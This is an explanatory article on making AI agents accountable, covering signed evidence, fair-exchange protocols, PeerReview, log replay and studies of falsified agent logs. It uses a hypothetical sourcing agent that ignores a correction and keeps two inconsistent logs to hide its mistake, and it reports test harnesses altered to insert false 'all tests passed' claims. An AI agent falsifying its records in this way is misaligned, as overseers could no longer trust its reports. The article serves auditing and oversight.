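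Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked this reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Their model allows any number of agents, who can run several exchanges at once or abandon them. They proved that each piece of evidence can exist only if the corresponding event took place. The owner's guarantee is weaker than the supplier's because her evidence shows that the sales agent could have fetched the key, not that it did.

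Timing is a weak point. Without a deadline, the purchasing agent could wait until the supplier had deleted the encrypted correction before submitting the key. The owner would then have full proof that the supplier received a message it could no longer read. A deadline limits this, but Kim, Park and Baek describe another attack in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*. If the third party removes the key at 18:00, the purchasing agent can submit it at 17:59 and disrupt the supplier's connection for the minute the key is available.

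Kim and colleagues let the recipient set an earlier limit. The sales agent might state in its receipt that the receipt is valid only if the key is public by 15:00, which leaves three hours to fetch the key. This requires the clocks to agree. Kim and colleagues also note that anyone who intercepted the encrypted message can read it once the key is public, so they change the protocol to let only the recipient work out the key.

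Neither version forces the supplier to take part. A sales agent that suspects bad news can ignore the first message, and the exchange is still fair in the technical sense because neither side gets anything. For corrections and cancellations, the owner should therefore use a delivery service that can provide evidence of transport, and agree with the supplier beforehand to accept this evidence.

### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

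Micali lists the drawbacks of a third party that takes part in every exchange: it must run day and night, it can become a bottleneck, and it may be liable if a crash loses somebody's receipt. Optimistic protocols involve the third party only when an exchange fails. Zhou and Gollmann presented their own optimistic protocol in *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997).

In Micali's version, the purchasing agent first sends the sales agent the correction and both agents' names, encrypted so that only the third party can decrypt them. The sales agent signs the encrypted message and returns it as a receipt. The purchasing agent then sends the correction in readable form, and the exchange ends after three messages. If the readable version never comes, the sales agent sends the encrypted message and its signature to the third party, which decrypts the correction for the sales agent and forwards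 the signature to the purchasing agent. If the third party didn't forward the signature, the sales agent could get the correction without giving the purchasing agent a receipt.

*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, deals with contracts, where each side wants the other's signature. One party can first send its signature encrypted so that only a third party can decrypt it, with a proof that the encrypted signature is valid. The other party can then safely send its own signature, because the third party can decrypt the first one if necessary.

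Their protocol also lets either party force an end to the exchange by contacting the third party. Earlier optimistic protocols relied on fixed time limits. A long limit could leave one party waiting, and a short one put the other at greater risk of being cheated.

### What fast-trading agents would gain and pay

This matters more when agents trade quickly. Suppose the supplier has committed to a price of £40 and the sourcing agent delays its signature. The sourcing agent can then complete the deal if the market price rises to £45, or buy elsewhere if the price falls to £35. The supplier's agent can't prevent this entirely, but Asokan and colleagues' protocol lets it end the exchange after two seconds instead of waiting for a deadline.

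Giving both parties evidence requires extra messages, which add delay. If each message takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, a signed message and a plain acknowledgement take 80 milliseconds. Micali's protocol takes 120 milliseconds when nothing goes wrong. The Zhou–Gollmann protocol takes about 200, because the agents must also request the key and wait for it. The added delay is negligible for a furniture purchase but could be too long for financial trading. The protocols differ much more in how much work they give the third party. If agents make 100,000 trades a day and one in a thousand fails, the third party in an optimistic protocol handles 100 cases instead of 100,000.

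Asokan and colleagues estimated in 1998 that an exchange would take only a few kilobytes of data and a couple of thousand multiplications of large numbers. However, their method depends on the mathematics of RSA and related signatures, so firms that move to post-quantum signatures would need a different method. The Zhou–Gollmann protocol works with any secure signature scheme.

Many trades don't need fair exchange. Pagnia and colleagues point out that if one item, such as a credit card payment, can be revoked, its owner can send it first and have it cancelled if nothing comes back. They also stress that a third party can verify an item only against a precise description. For example, it can check that the signature on an order for 500 chairs is valid, but not whether the buyer wanted that many. For small purchases, a signed acknowledgement is probably enough, and agents could reserve fair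 exchange for large orders.

### When somebody steals the key

All this evidence depends on private keys staying private. Suppose the sourcing firm answers the supplier's claim by saying that a thief stole its key and placed the order. The firm has had its certificate revoked, so nobody should accept new signatures from that key. But the order is dated 1 December, before the revocation, and a thief could have written any date on it.

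ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020), the current standard for non-repudiation with digital signatures, therefore requires either the party that creates the evidence or the party that checks it to use a time-stamping service or a similar service that records hashes. This also keeps the evidence usable after the certificate expires. The supplier has the most to lose, so it should have the order time-stamped on arrival.

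Two possible histories show what the stamp can settle:

| Time | If the theft came after the order | If the theft came before the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November, 22:00 | | A thief copies the key |
| 1 December, 14:05 | Somebody signs the order | Somebody signs the order |
| 1 December, 14:06 | The supplier has it time-stamped | The supplier has it time-stamped |
| 2 December, 03:00 | A thief copies the key | |
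| 3 December, 09:00 | The firm notices and has the certificate revoked | The firm notices and has the certificate revoked |

In the first history, the stamp disproves the firm's excuse. It shows that the signature existed at 14:06 on 1 December, and the thief didn't have the key until the next day. Without the stamp, the supplier couldn't rule out that the thief signed the order on 2 December and backdated it.

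In the second history, the stamp is just as genuine but doesn't identify the signer. Either the thief or the sourcing agent could have signed the order at 14:05, and either signature would be valid. The supplier did nothing wrong, because the certificate was still good when it checked. Who bears the loss is then a legal question.

The supplier can't easily tell which history is true. It can prove when the signature existed and when the revocation took effect, but the time of the theft usually comes from the sourcing firm's own investigation. A revocation notice can include an earlier date for the suspected theft, but the certificate authority normally has to rely on the key's owner for that date, and here the owner is the firm, which stands to gain £20,000 by choosing 30 November.

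Other records may help. If the firm's log shows its own agent requesting the order at 14:05, and the firm had that log time-stamped the same evening, the firm will struggle to blame a thief for the order. A log without such a request proves less, because the firm's own harness wrote it.

Firms can also shorten the period in doubt by replacing keys often. If the sourcing agent had been given a new key every hour, and suppliers rejected the old ones, a key copied on 30 November would have been useless by the time of the order. But a thief who still had access to the firm's server could have used the new key too.

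## Distributed systems that expose their faulty members

Signed orders and receipts can prove what the sourcing agent sent, but not whether it should have sent it. Somebody has to check that by comparing its messages with what it was supposed to do. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way for the members of a distributed system to do this for one another. A distributed system is a set of computers, called nodes, that work together by exchanging messages. The nodes may belong to firms that don't trust each other, as in the chair order.

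PeerReview was designed for ordinary programs, so suppose for now that the sourcing agent is one. Its only rule is to order the latest quantity its customer gave it.

### How PeerReview works

Every node has a key pair tied to its identity and a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that check it. The sourcing firm's witnesses might be the shop, the supplier and an accounting firm. The order for 500 chairs would go through these steps:

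1. The sourcing agent adds the order to its log, a hash chain of every message it sends or receives. The log also contains the program's other inputs and occasional snapshots of its state.
2. It sends the order with an authenticator, which is its signature on the new entry's position and hash. It includes the previous hash, so the supplier can recalculate the new one and confirm that the entry contains this order.
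3. The sales agent logs the order with the authenticator, and acknowledges it with an authenticator of its own. Each side can now prove that the other logged the message. Neither can log a message that it never received, because the entry would lack the sender's authenticator.
4. The supplier forwards the sourcing agent's authenticator to the sourcing firm's witnesses. From time to time, each witness takes the earliest and latest authenticators it has and demands every entry between them. The entries must form one chain that matches all the authenticators.
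5. The witness replays the log. It starts a trusted copy of the agent's program, called the reference implementation, from a snapshot and feeds it the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from the logged ones, the node is faulty, and anyone can repeat the replay to confirm it.
6. If the sourcing agent doesn't respond, the witnesses send it a challenge, such as a demand for missing entries. Other nodes can fetch unanswered challenges and proofs of faults from the witnesses, so all honest nodes eventually reach the same conclusion.

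### Suspected and exposed nodes

PeerReview distinguishes exposed nodes from suspected ones. A node is permanently exposed once there is proof of its fault. A node that has yet to answer a challenge is only suspected, because a slow network can look just like a refusal. Correct nodes stop dealing with a suspected node until it responds.

This helps with a problem that fair exchange left open, where the sales agent ignores an unwelcome correction. Under PeerReview, the purchasing agent would give the correction to the supplier's witnesses. The witnesses couldn't prove bad faith, but the supplier would lose business until it acknowledged the message.

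Haeberlen and colleagues state two guarantees, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a node never acknowledges a correct node's message, every correct node eventually suspects it permanently. It also means that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty node involved. Accuracy means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever. An honest firm can therefore always clear itself by answering challenges and producing its log.

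These guarantees assume that programs are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. They also assume that messages arrive if nodes resend them often enough, that nobody can forge a correct node's signature, and that each node or at least one of its witnesses is honest. A faulty node may escape detection if all its witnesses are dishonest, but the system still won't falsely expose honest nodes.

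Completeness doesn't guarantee that PeerReview will expose the node that misbehaved first. Suppose the sourcing agent sends a forbidden order, and the supplier knowingly hides it but ships the chairs. PeerReview would still satisfy completeness if it exposed only the supplier.

If two dishonest nodes exchange a forbidden message and then behave towards everyone else as correct nodes could, nobody can detect the fault, because it affects no correct node. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults of little practical relevance. They might matter to a shop owner, though, if her agent had three acceptable suppliers and picked the one that paid the agent's operator a secret commission. PeerReview also can't detect false reports about the outside world, such as the paper's example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

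### A sourcing agent with two logs

Suppose the purchasing agent really does ask for 500 chairs, then corrects this to 50 at 14:04. The sourcing agent acknowledges the correction but orders 500 at 14:05 anyway. To hide its mistake, it keeps two logs. The toy hash function that divides by 97 gives these hashes (PeerReview also hashes each entry's position and type, which the toy version leaves out):

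| Position | Log for the shop | Hash | Log for the supplier | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: 500 chairs (50040) | 85 | Instruction: 500 chairs (50040) | 85 |
| 2 | Correction: 50 chairs (85 5040) | 82 | Order: 500 chairs (85 50040) | 72 |

Neither log shows any sign of misconduct by the agent. In the shop's version, the agent has received a correction and hasn't ordered anything yet. In the supplier's version, it was asked for 500 chairs and ordered 500. Every message has its sender's genuine signature, and both logs would pass a replay.

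But the shop has an authenticator for position 2 with hash 82, and the supplier has one for the same position with hash 72. A witness that receives both has proof of equivocation. The agent could try to avoid this by numbering the order 3, since PeerReview allows gaps in numbering, but the witness would then demand a chain from 82 to 72. Adding the order after the correction gives 93 instead, and with a real hash function the firm couldn't find any entries that lead to the right value.

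A single accurate log wouldn't have protected the firm either. It would contain the instruction, the correction and the order for 500, and the replay would fail because the reference implementation orders 50.

The supplier could try to protect the sourcing firm by withholding the firm's authenticator. PeerReview therefore makes witnesses extract other nodes' authenticators from the logs they audit and forward them to those nodes' witnesses. If the supplier also removes the order from its own log, it can't explain why it sent an invoice.

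### Tests and overhead

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to a network file system, the peer-to-peer email service ePOST, and a video streaming system in which viewers pass the stream to one another. In one test, three faulty ePOST nodes claimed that a stored object didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and the service restored the object from its archive. In the streaming system, a viewer who refused to pass on any video lost access to the stream. A viewer who passed on video only when challenged still received most of the video, but had to send more data than an honest viewer.

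| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| ePOST traffic per node, five witnesses | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |
| Time for a minimal file-server request | 0.08 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| File-server throughput, two witnesses | Full speed | About one third |

The file servers slowed down because each also had to replay the logs of two others. When the servers postponed audits until quiet periods, they handled short bursts of requests at almost full speed. An ePOST node's log grew by 14.4 MB an hour, or about 125 GB a year.

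The overhead is a bigger problem in large systems. If up to 10% of 10,000 nodes may be faulty, a node needs 1,000 witnesses to be certain that they aren't all faulty. But ten randomly chosen witnesses have only a one in ten billion chance (0.1^10) of all being faulty, and the chance of this happening to any of the 10,000 nodes is about one in a million. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that if ePOST accepted that risk, and a similar risk of missing any given fault, it could grow on home broadband from about 130 nodes to more than 10,000.

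### Replaying a whole computer

Programmers have to adapt each program to PeerReview and remove anything that could make a replay differ. The file system alone needed a 467-line change to the Linux kernel. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids these changes by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. The program that runs the virtual machine logs the machine's network messages and everything else that could make a replay differ, such as the exact moment of each hardware interrupt. An auditor starts with the same software and replays the log.

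The auditor doesn't need to trust the recording program. If the sourcing firm tampers with the log, it won't match the authenticators. If the firm tampers with the software instead, the replay will fail at any message the machine sent that the agreed software couldn't have sent.

The researchers tested this on Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 real cheats and concluded that the system could detect all of them, then confirmed this by running four. But only four of the 26, including one that gives a player unlimited ammunition, would be detected no matter how they were built. A skilled player could rebuild the others to work from outside the virtual machine. For example, a separate program could aim the player's gun by sending false mouse movements, which would look like genuine input in the replay.

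Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and produced 148 MB of compressed log per hour. A full replay took about as long as the game. The prototype could give each virtual machine only one processor core, because replaying several cores at once is much harder.

An audit can't find bugs in the agreed software, because the replay repeats them. If the sourcing agent's approved program adds a zero to every order, the order for 500 chairs will pass the audit.

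### Random choices that others can check

Programs that use random numbers make different choices on each run. An auditor can repeat those choices with the seed, the starting value from which the program calculates its random numbers, but the seed also reveals the program's future choices. If the shop's accounting agent checks a random 1% of invoices, a supplier that learned the seed could overcharge on the other 99%.

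*CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) solves this with a chain of numbers that only one party can extend but anyone can check. For example, the shop could use its miniature RSA key to build a chain starting at 93. It applies its private key to 93 to get 37, then to 37 to get 119, and uses the hashes of 37 and 119 as its random numbers. An auditor can use the public key to get from 119 back to 37 and then to 93, but can't calculate what comes after 119. The node and its witnesses choose the starting value together, so the node can't pick one that suits it.

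With a 1024-bit key, Backes and colleagues could generate a random number in 19 microseconds and check it in 6.1 microseconds. However, CSAR depends on RSA, which is not post-quantum.

### Cheaper designs for narrower problems

The three firms could also keep one shared log on several servers. Widely used protocols such as Raft keep the copies identical even if some servers crash, but a single dishonest server can defeat them. The server currently in charge could send half of the others an order for 50 chairs as the next entry and send the rest an order for 500.

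*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) makes servers sign the entries they accept and the votes that put a server in charge. If two honest servers end up with different entries in the same position, these signatures identify at least one faulty server. Copying entries to another server takes 162 extra bytes per exchange, compared with 388 for PeerReview, even with its witnesses switched off. Adding the design to Raft cut peak throughput by 12% and increased the delay by 46%, or 44 milliseconds. In a test system for a central bank's digital currency, throughput fell by only 2.2%. But the design checks only that the servers agree, so it can't detect a mistaken order that they all accept.

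*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) moves part of the work into a network card. The card adds a counter and an authentication code to each outgoing message, and the receiving card rejects any message that is out of sequence. This prevents equivocation when a node sends the same series of messages to several others, so PeerReview's witnesses no longer need to exchange large numbers of authenticators. Versions of PeerReview that used secure areas of ordinary processors had 3.7 to 5.4 times as much delay as the version built this way. The researchers didn't have enough cards for this test, so they imitated the cards' delays in software. The design requires everyone to trust the cards' manufacturer.

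### A formal definition of accountability

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt gave a general definition of accountability in 2010. They imagine a judge, which is a procedure that examines the evidence and may issue a verdict such as "A is dishonest" or "A or B is dishonest". A party counts as dishonest if it departed from the program it was supposed to run, whatever the reason. A system is accountable for a particular goal if its judge meets two conditions, apart from a negligible or agreed chance of error:

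- **Fairness:** every verdict is true, so the judge never blames a party that followed its program.
- **Completeness:** whenever the goal fails, the judge issues a verdict that is as specific as the definition's user requires.

The strictest version, individual accountability, requires the judge to name a particular party. Suppose the goal is for every order to match the latest instruction the sourcing agent acknowledged. If the agents sign their messages, the judge can name the sourcing firm. If the firm and the supplier instead protect the order with a shared secret key, the judge can tell only that one of them wrote it.

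The definition doesn't require the judge to find every dishonest party, which would be impossible because a dishonest party can behave like an honest one. It also treats a bug, a stolen key and a deliberate fraud alike. A verdict against the sourcing firm would therefore show that its system broke the rules, not that anyone at the firm intended it to.

### Replaying a language model

Suppose the sourcing agent uses a language model again. Its harness is still ordinary code, so a witness can replay it if the log contains the model's responses, the results of tool calls and the times the harness read from the clock. The replay would show whether the model wrote "50" and the harness sent "500". But the sourcing firm could put a false response in the log, much as a Counterstrike player could feed in false mouse movements. The model's provider could prevent this by signing each response together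 with a hash of the prompt.

To check the response itself, a witness must run the model again, but the same prompt often produces a different response. One reason is that models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from several likely ones. The harness can avoid this randomness by always taking the most likely token, or the witness can repeat the random choices using the logged seed.

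Even then, responses can differ because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first, then 100, gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different too.

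In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different responses. It then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. That slowdown is acceptable for an agent that places large orders, but a provider with millions of customers may not want it.

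Statistical checks tolerate small differences. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues described a test in which a checker runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and measures how far the provider's tokens depart from the expected ones. Within 300 tokens, the test could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Such a test could also help with a single suspicious token. A logged response of "500" is strong evidence of tampering or a fault if the trusted copy is nearly certain that the order should say "50", but little evidence if the copy finds both almost equally likely.

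Both methods require access to the model. The owner's accountant can download an open model, but only the provider can rerun a private one. The provider may also have retired that version by the time of the dispute. The sourcing firm should therefore record the exact model version and settings, keep the full prompt, and get the provider to agree in advance to rerun disputed requests.

A successful replay would show that the sourcing firm ran the agreed model on the logged prompt, but not that the response was right. If the model misread 50 as 500, a repeatable system would misread it again, and the audit would pass. Passing would still help the firm, because it would rule out tampering with the response. The parties could then change parts of the prompt and rerun the model to investigate the cause of the error.

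### When the instructions are in ordinary language

PeerReview can identify a node as faulty because a reference implementation defines correct behaviour exactly. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that it therefore detects violations of a protocol's rules but not behaviour that obeys the rules while defeating their purpose. For example, if a shared storage system lets users contribute any amount of space, PeerReview would not identify a user who contributes none as faulty.

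Agents often have no such definition. Suppose the owner writes, "Get us about 50 decent chairs, good value." The supplier sells them in boxes of 12, so the sourcing agent could order 48 or 60. It could also choose a cheaper chair that may not last. Running the same agent 100 times would show which choice it usually makes, but not which choices the owner allowed. An order for 60 wouldn't be a fault just because the agent ordered 48 in 97 of the runs, and an order for 500 wouldn't be correct even if the agent placed it every time.

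The parties can turn some instructions into exact rules. Haeberlen and colleagues note that auditors can check a log against formal rules instead of replaying a program. In the original chair order, two rules would be enough: the total must not exceed £2,000, and the quantity must match the latest instruction unless the owner approves a change. A witness could then find the fault from the signed messages alone, without running the model.

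"Decent" and "good value" can't become exact rules without losing some of their meaning. A person or another language model could judge whether the agent met them, but either might be wrong. If the system exposed nodes based on these judgements, it could no longer guarantee that it never exposes a correct node. It should therefore treat such a judgement only as grounds for suspicion and give the sourcing firm a chance to explain its choice.

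## Whether an agent's log is true when it is written

A witness who replays the sourcing agent's log or checks it against exact rules can rely on the result only if the entries are true. Signatures and hash chains show only that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it.

Dai and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They used five harnesses for coding agents, which had the same role as the sourcing firm's harness, and fourteen programming tasks, eight modelled on real incidents and six taken from a standard collection of software bugs. They ran each task twice on each harness with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. They then did another 140 runs with DeepSeek V4, and 84 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

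### False records that pass their checks

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

Log entries can also go missing without any tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but it saved neither the reply nor its own rejection. It did the same with calls that contained an argument it didn't accept. The saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, with gaps in 19 of the 28 runs. Such gaps were less common in the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses,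 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's record can contain a command that the model requested but the harness never carried out. The sourcing agent's record might therefore include a cancellation that the harness never sent.

Dai and colleagues also had language models from two companies examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Both companies' models found that no framework kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, and one of these added a checksum that it calculated itself. The other thirteen had neither. The sample left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. A firm could also add an outside recorder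 of its own.

### Why careful reading isn't enough

An auditor who has only the harness's record can still check it for anything odd. Dai and colleagues tested how well three language models and a group of people could do this. Each reader received a record, the output of the failing test from before the run, and the final code changes. One task was to name the fault the agent had been trying to fix. Another was to decide whether somebody had altered the record. For this second task, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy.

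| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered copy altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority vote | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful for finding faults, because no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it had only the final code. But the models were poor at spotting alterations. If 100 of 1,000 records were false, then at the rates in the table Claude would flag 49 false records and 45 clean ones, and Gemini would flag 85 false records and 378 clean ones. Neither result would justify accusing the sourcing firm of forgery.

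These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers refined their method until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Cruder forgeries would presumably be easier to spot.

The models also overstated the strength of their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% of its quotations this way, DeepSeek 94% and Gemini 96%. A mechanical check of who had written each passage found that the true figures were 69%, 48% and 41%. Even these figures include tool output that the harness had saved, and only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. An auditor who uses a language model to summarise the sourcing firm's log should check separately who wrote each passage the model relies on.

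The wording of the question also made a large difference. When the researchers asked Claude whether a record was a faithful account, it flagged the invented statement about the tests in all 14 records that contained it. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the same statement as the agent's own report in all 14. Neither Claude nor DeepSeek could distinguish records with a missing reply from honest ones, even when the researchers asked directly.

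### A second writer

Even a better reader couldn't tell from the log alone whether entries are missing. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the purchasing agent's correction reached the sourcing firm, but the harness left it out of the log. In the other, no correction came. The log is the same in both, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both, and a definite answer would be wrong in one of them. Signing the log or giving its latest hash to an outsider doesn't help, because the signature and hash would also be the same in both histories. To show that a log is complete, the firm needs an independent record that would reveal anything missing. Showing that a log is incomplete is much easier, since one genuine message missing from it is enough.

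Dai and colleagues built such a record. Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so they put a recorder at both points. One logs every request to the model and every reply. The other logs every program the harness starts and every file that changes. Together they produce a ledger that the harness can't edit. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public service time-stamps its latest hash.

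An auditor compares the ledger with the harness's own record in both directions. For the sourcing agent, the comparison might find this:

| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reply: "Please confirm the quantity" | No such entry | Left out |
| Model's tool call: order 500 chairs | Model's tool call: order 500 chairs | Match |
| No such entry | Model's reply: "The shop has confirmed 500" | Invented |

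A program compares the record with the ledger by matching text, so the result doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. It looks for each ledger entry in the record to find omissions, and for each record entry in the ledger to find invented or changed entries. Each record format needs a short set of rules for dividing a record into entries. Most also need a list of exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately add, such as an error message.

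| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek runs, all five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exception before any of those records existed. The check for omissions correctly reported 15 of the 84 clean records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from those 15. The reverse check was also strict enough to detect mismatches, since it flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with ledgers from the wrong runs.

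The other two rows need qualification. The researchers used the same rules for the second, but they counted five of the 52 alterations as found only after correcting how they read one harness's database. In the third, the reverse check flagged 37 clean records under the exceptions they had listed beforehand, and one after they added more exceptions. A firm that introduces this method with a new harness should expect similar false alarms until it has adjusted the rules.

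In separate trials, attempts to write false entries that would pass the checks revealed one gap. After the researchers closed it, every further attempt failed.

The recorder at the model boundary typically added about a millisecond to each call. On the GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses, the ledger took up 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked. Most of this was repeated copies, and the necessary contents alone would have taken up 1.08 times as much storage as the records.

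### What the ledger can't see

A harness can also send the model the same false information that it writes in its record. Dai and colleagues had a harness report failed tests as passed in both places. The ledger then also contained the false result, because the harness had sent it to the model. But the recorder on the other side had logged the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarm in 14 runs with accurate reports.

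A false entry about the chair order is harder to detect. If the sourcing firm's harness receives an instruction for 50 chairs and sends the model one for 500, no program fails, so no exit code reveals the change. The reverse check also skips the prompts that a harness writes, because neither recorder can confirm where their contents came from. The design would therefore miss the most important false entry in this dispute. To catch it, the parties need a record of the message made before it reached the harness, such as the purchasing agent's signed instruction or a copy from an outside gateway.

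Changes to the last tool output of a run can also go undetected, because a harness often saves that output without sending it back to the model, and the ledger then has only an exit code for it. One of the two alterations missed in the first row of the table was of this kind. In the chair order, the last output might be the supplier's confirmation, "500 chairs, shipping Thursday". If the harness changed 500 to 50 in its record, the ledger wouldn't reveal the change.

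The tests also covered only coding, no task ran for more than seven minutes, and a single operator ran them all. More importantly, the design assumes that this operator is honest. That is reasonable when a company wants to find faults in a harness that somebody else wrote. But the sourcing firm would run both the harness and the ledger, so it could rewrite both to match.

The model's provider may hold a copy that the firm can't change. For the GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and both checks gave the same findings when run on the copies. For the two harnesses the researchers added later, the provider returned only 72% and 74% of the calls. If the sourcing firm runs an open model on its own servers, no outside provider has a copy.

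### True logs that lack the necessary fields

Even a true log may omit the fact in dispute. Nian and colleagues turn their five questions for an auditor into five dimensions of auditability, each of which can fail while the other four hold:

| Dimension | What the chair order's log would need |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The order, with its quantity and price |
| Lifecycle coverage | The steps around it, such as a rejected first attempt, a retry or an approval |
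| Policy checkability | Every field needed to apply the owner's £2,000 limit |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the sourcing agent back to the owner |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes |

They also give a short proof that an auditor can't decide whether an action complied with a rule if the log lacks any field the rule requires. For example, a rule that any order above £2,000 needs the owner's approval requires two fields, the amount and the approval. If no relevant entry records approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the £20,000 order complied, however many other events the log contains. The proposition is slightly too strict for some rules, since a £500 order complies with this one whether or not anyone approved it. But the disputed order is above the limit, so the missing field does make its compliance undecidable.

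A false field can do more damage than a missing one. If the harness writes "approved" when nobody approved anything, the policy check will pass the order. Signing doesn't prevent this, yet signed records get the highest grade on Nian and colleagues' scale of integrity. All 28 false records from aider would have received the second-highest grade, which is for hash-chained logs. Zhao, who also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, has since treated completeness as a separate condition from integrity.

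Nian and colleagues argue that collecting good records needn't slow agents down much. Their evidence comes from Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against the firm's policies before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also signs a record of the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, which is negligible when a language model often takes seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Such a program could have held the £20,000 order until the owner approved it, if its policies had included her limit. Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than it records who gave that agent the task.

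If the logs are missing, an auditor may still recover some of what happened from the agents' text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, so that someone with the secret keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its score for identifying agents fell to between 21% and 24%, though other methods scored 4% at most. The method might show which agent wrote a long negotiation email, but an order for 500 chairs probably contains too few words for a clear pattern. The method also can't repair an altered log or check whether the agents followed a policy.

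The same group built all the tools behind this evidence and tested them separately. Nobody has yet shown an audit of one deployed system across all five dimensions.

### Who could be the second writer between firms

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every kind of important action, such as a mail gateway or the server that issues permissions, and regularly comparing its record with the agent's. Inside one company, another team can do this, but the shop owner needs a writer that the sourcing firm doesn't control. Between firms, there are several candidates:

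| Possible second writer | What it could record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sourcing agent's model provider | The prompt and the model's reply | It may not keep every call |
| The sourcing firm's cloud host | Programs and network connections | It usually can't read encrypted messages |
| The shop | The instruction that its agent sent | It doesn't want to pay |
| The supplier | The order that it received | It wants to be paid |
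| An outside message gateway | Messages between the firms | Agents might use another route |
| The bank | The payment | It sees neither the instruction nor, usually, the quantity |

The model provider is probably the best single choice for checking the sourcing firm's log, because it has no stake in the chair order. If its copy of the prompt contains an instruction for 50 chairs and the model's reply contains an order for 500, then a log in which the model received an instruction for 500 must be false. But if the prompt contains 500, the provider can't tell whether the purchasing agent asked for that many or the harness changed the number. To settle this, the owner needs the instruction as her agent sent it, with a signed receipt from the sourcing firm.

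She may also have trouble getting the provider's copy, because the sourcing firm is the provider's customer and she is not. Her contract with the firm should therefore require it to release the relevant calls, and the provider should sign them so that the firm can't edit them on the way. She may need to request them quickly. Dai and colleagues retrieved their copies within 24 hours, so their results don't show how long a provider would keep them.

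*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough arrangement, starting from the premise that "the record is produced by the suspects". It places witnesses on calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and the handing over of tasks. The witnesses are separate programs with protected signing keys. They number the entries on each channel, so a later omission leaves a gap. For the chair order, Dai and colleagues' ledger lacks a witness on messages between agents. Such a witness would record the instruction before the sourcing firm's harness could change it.

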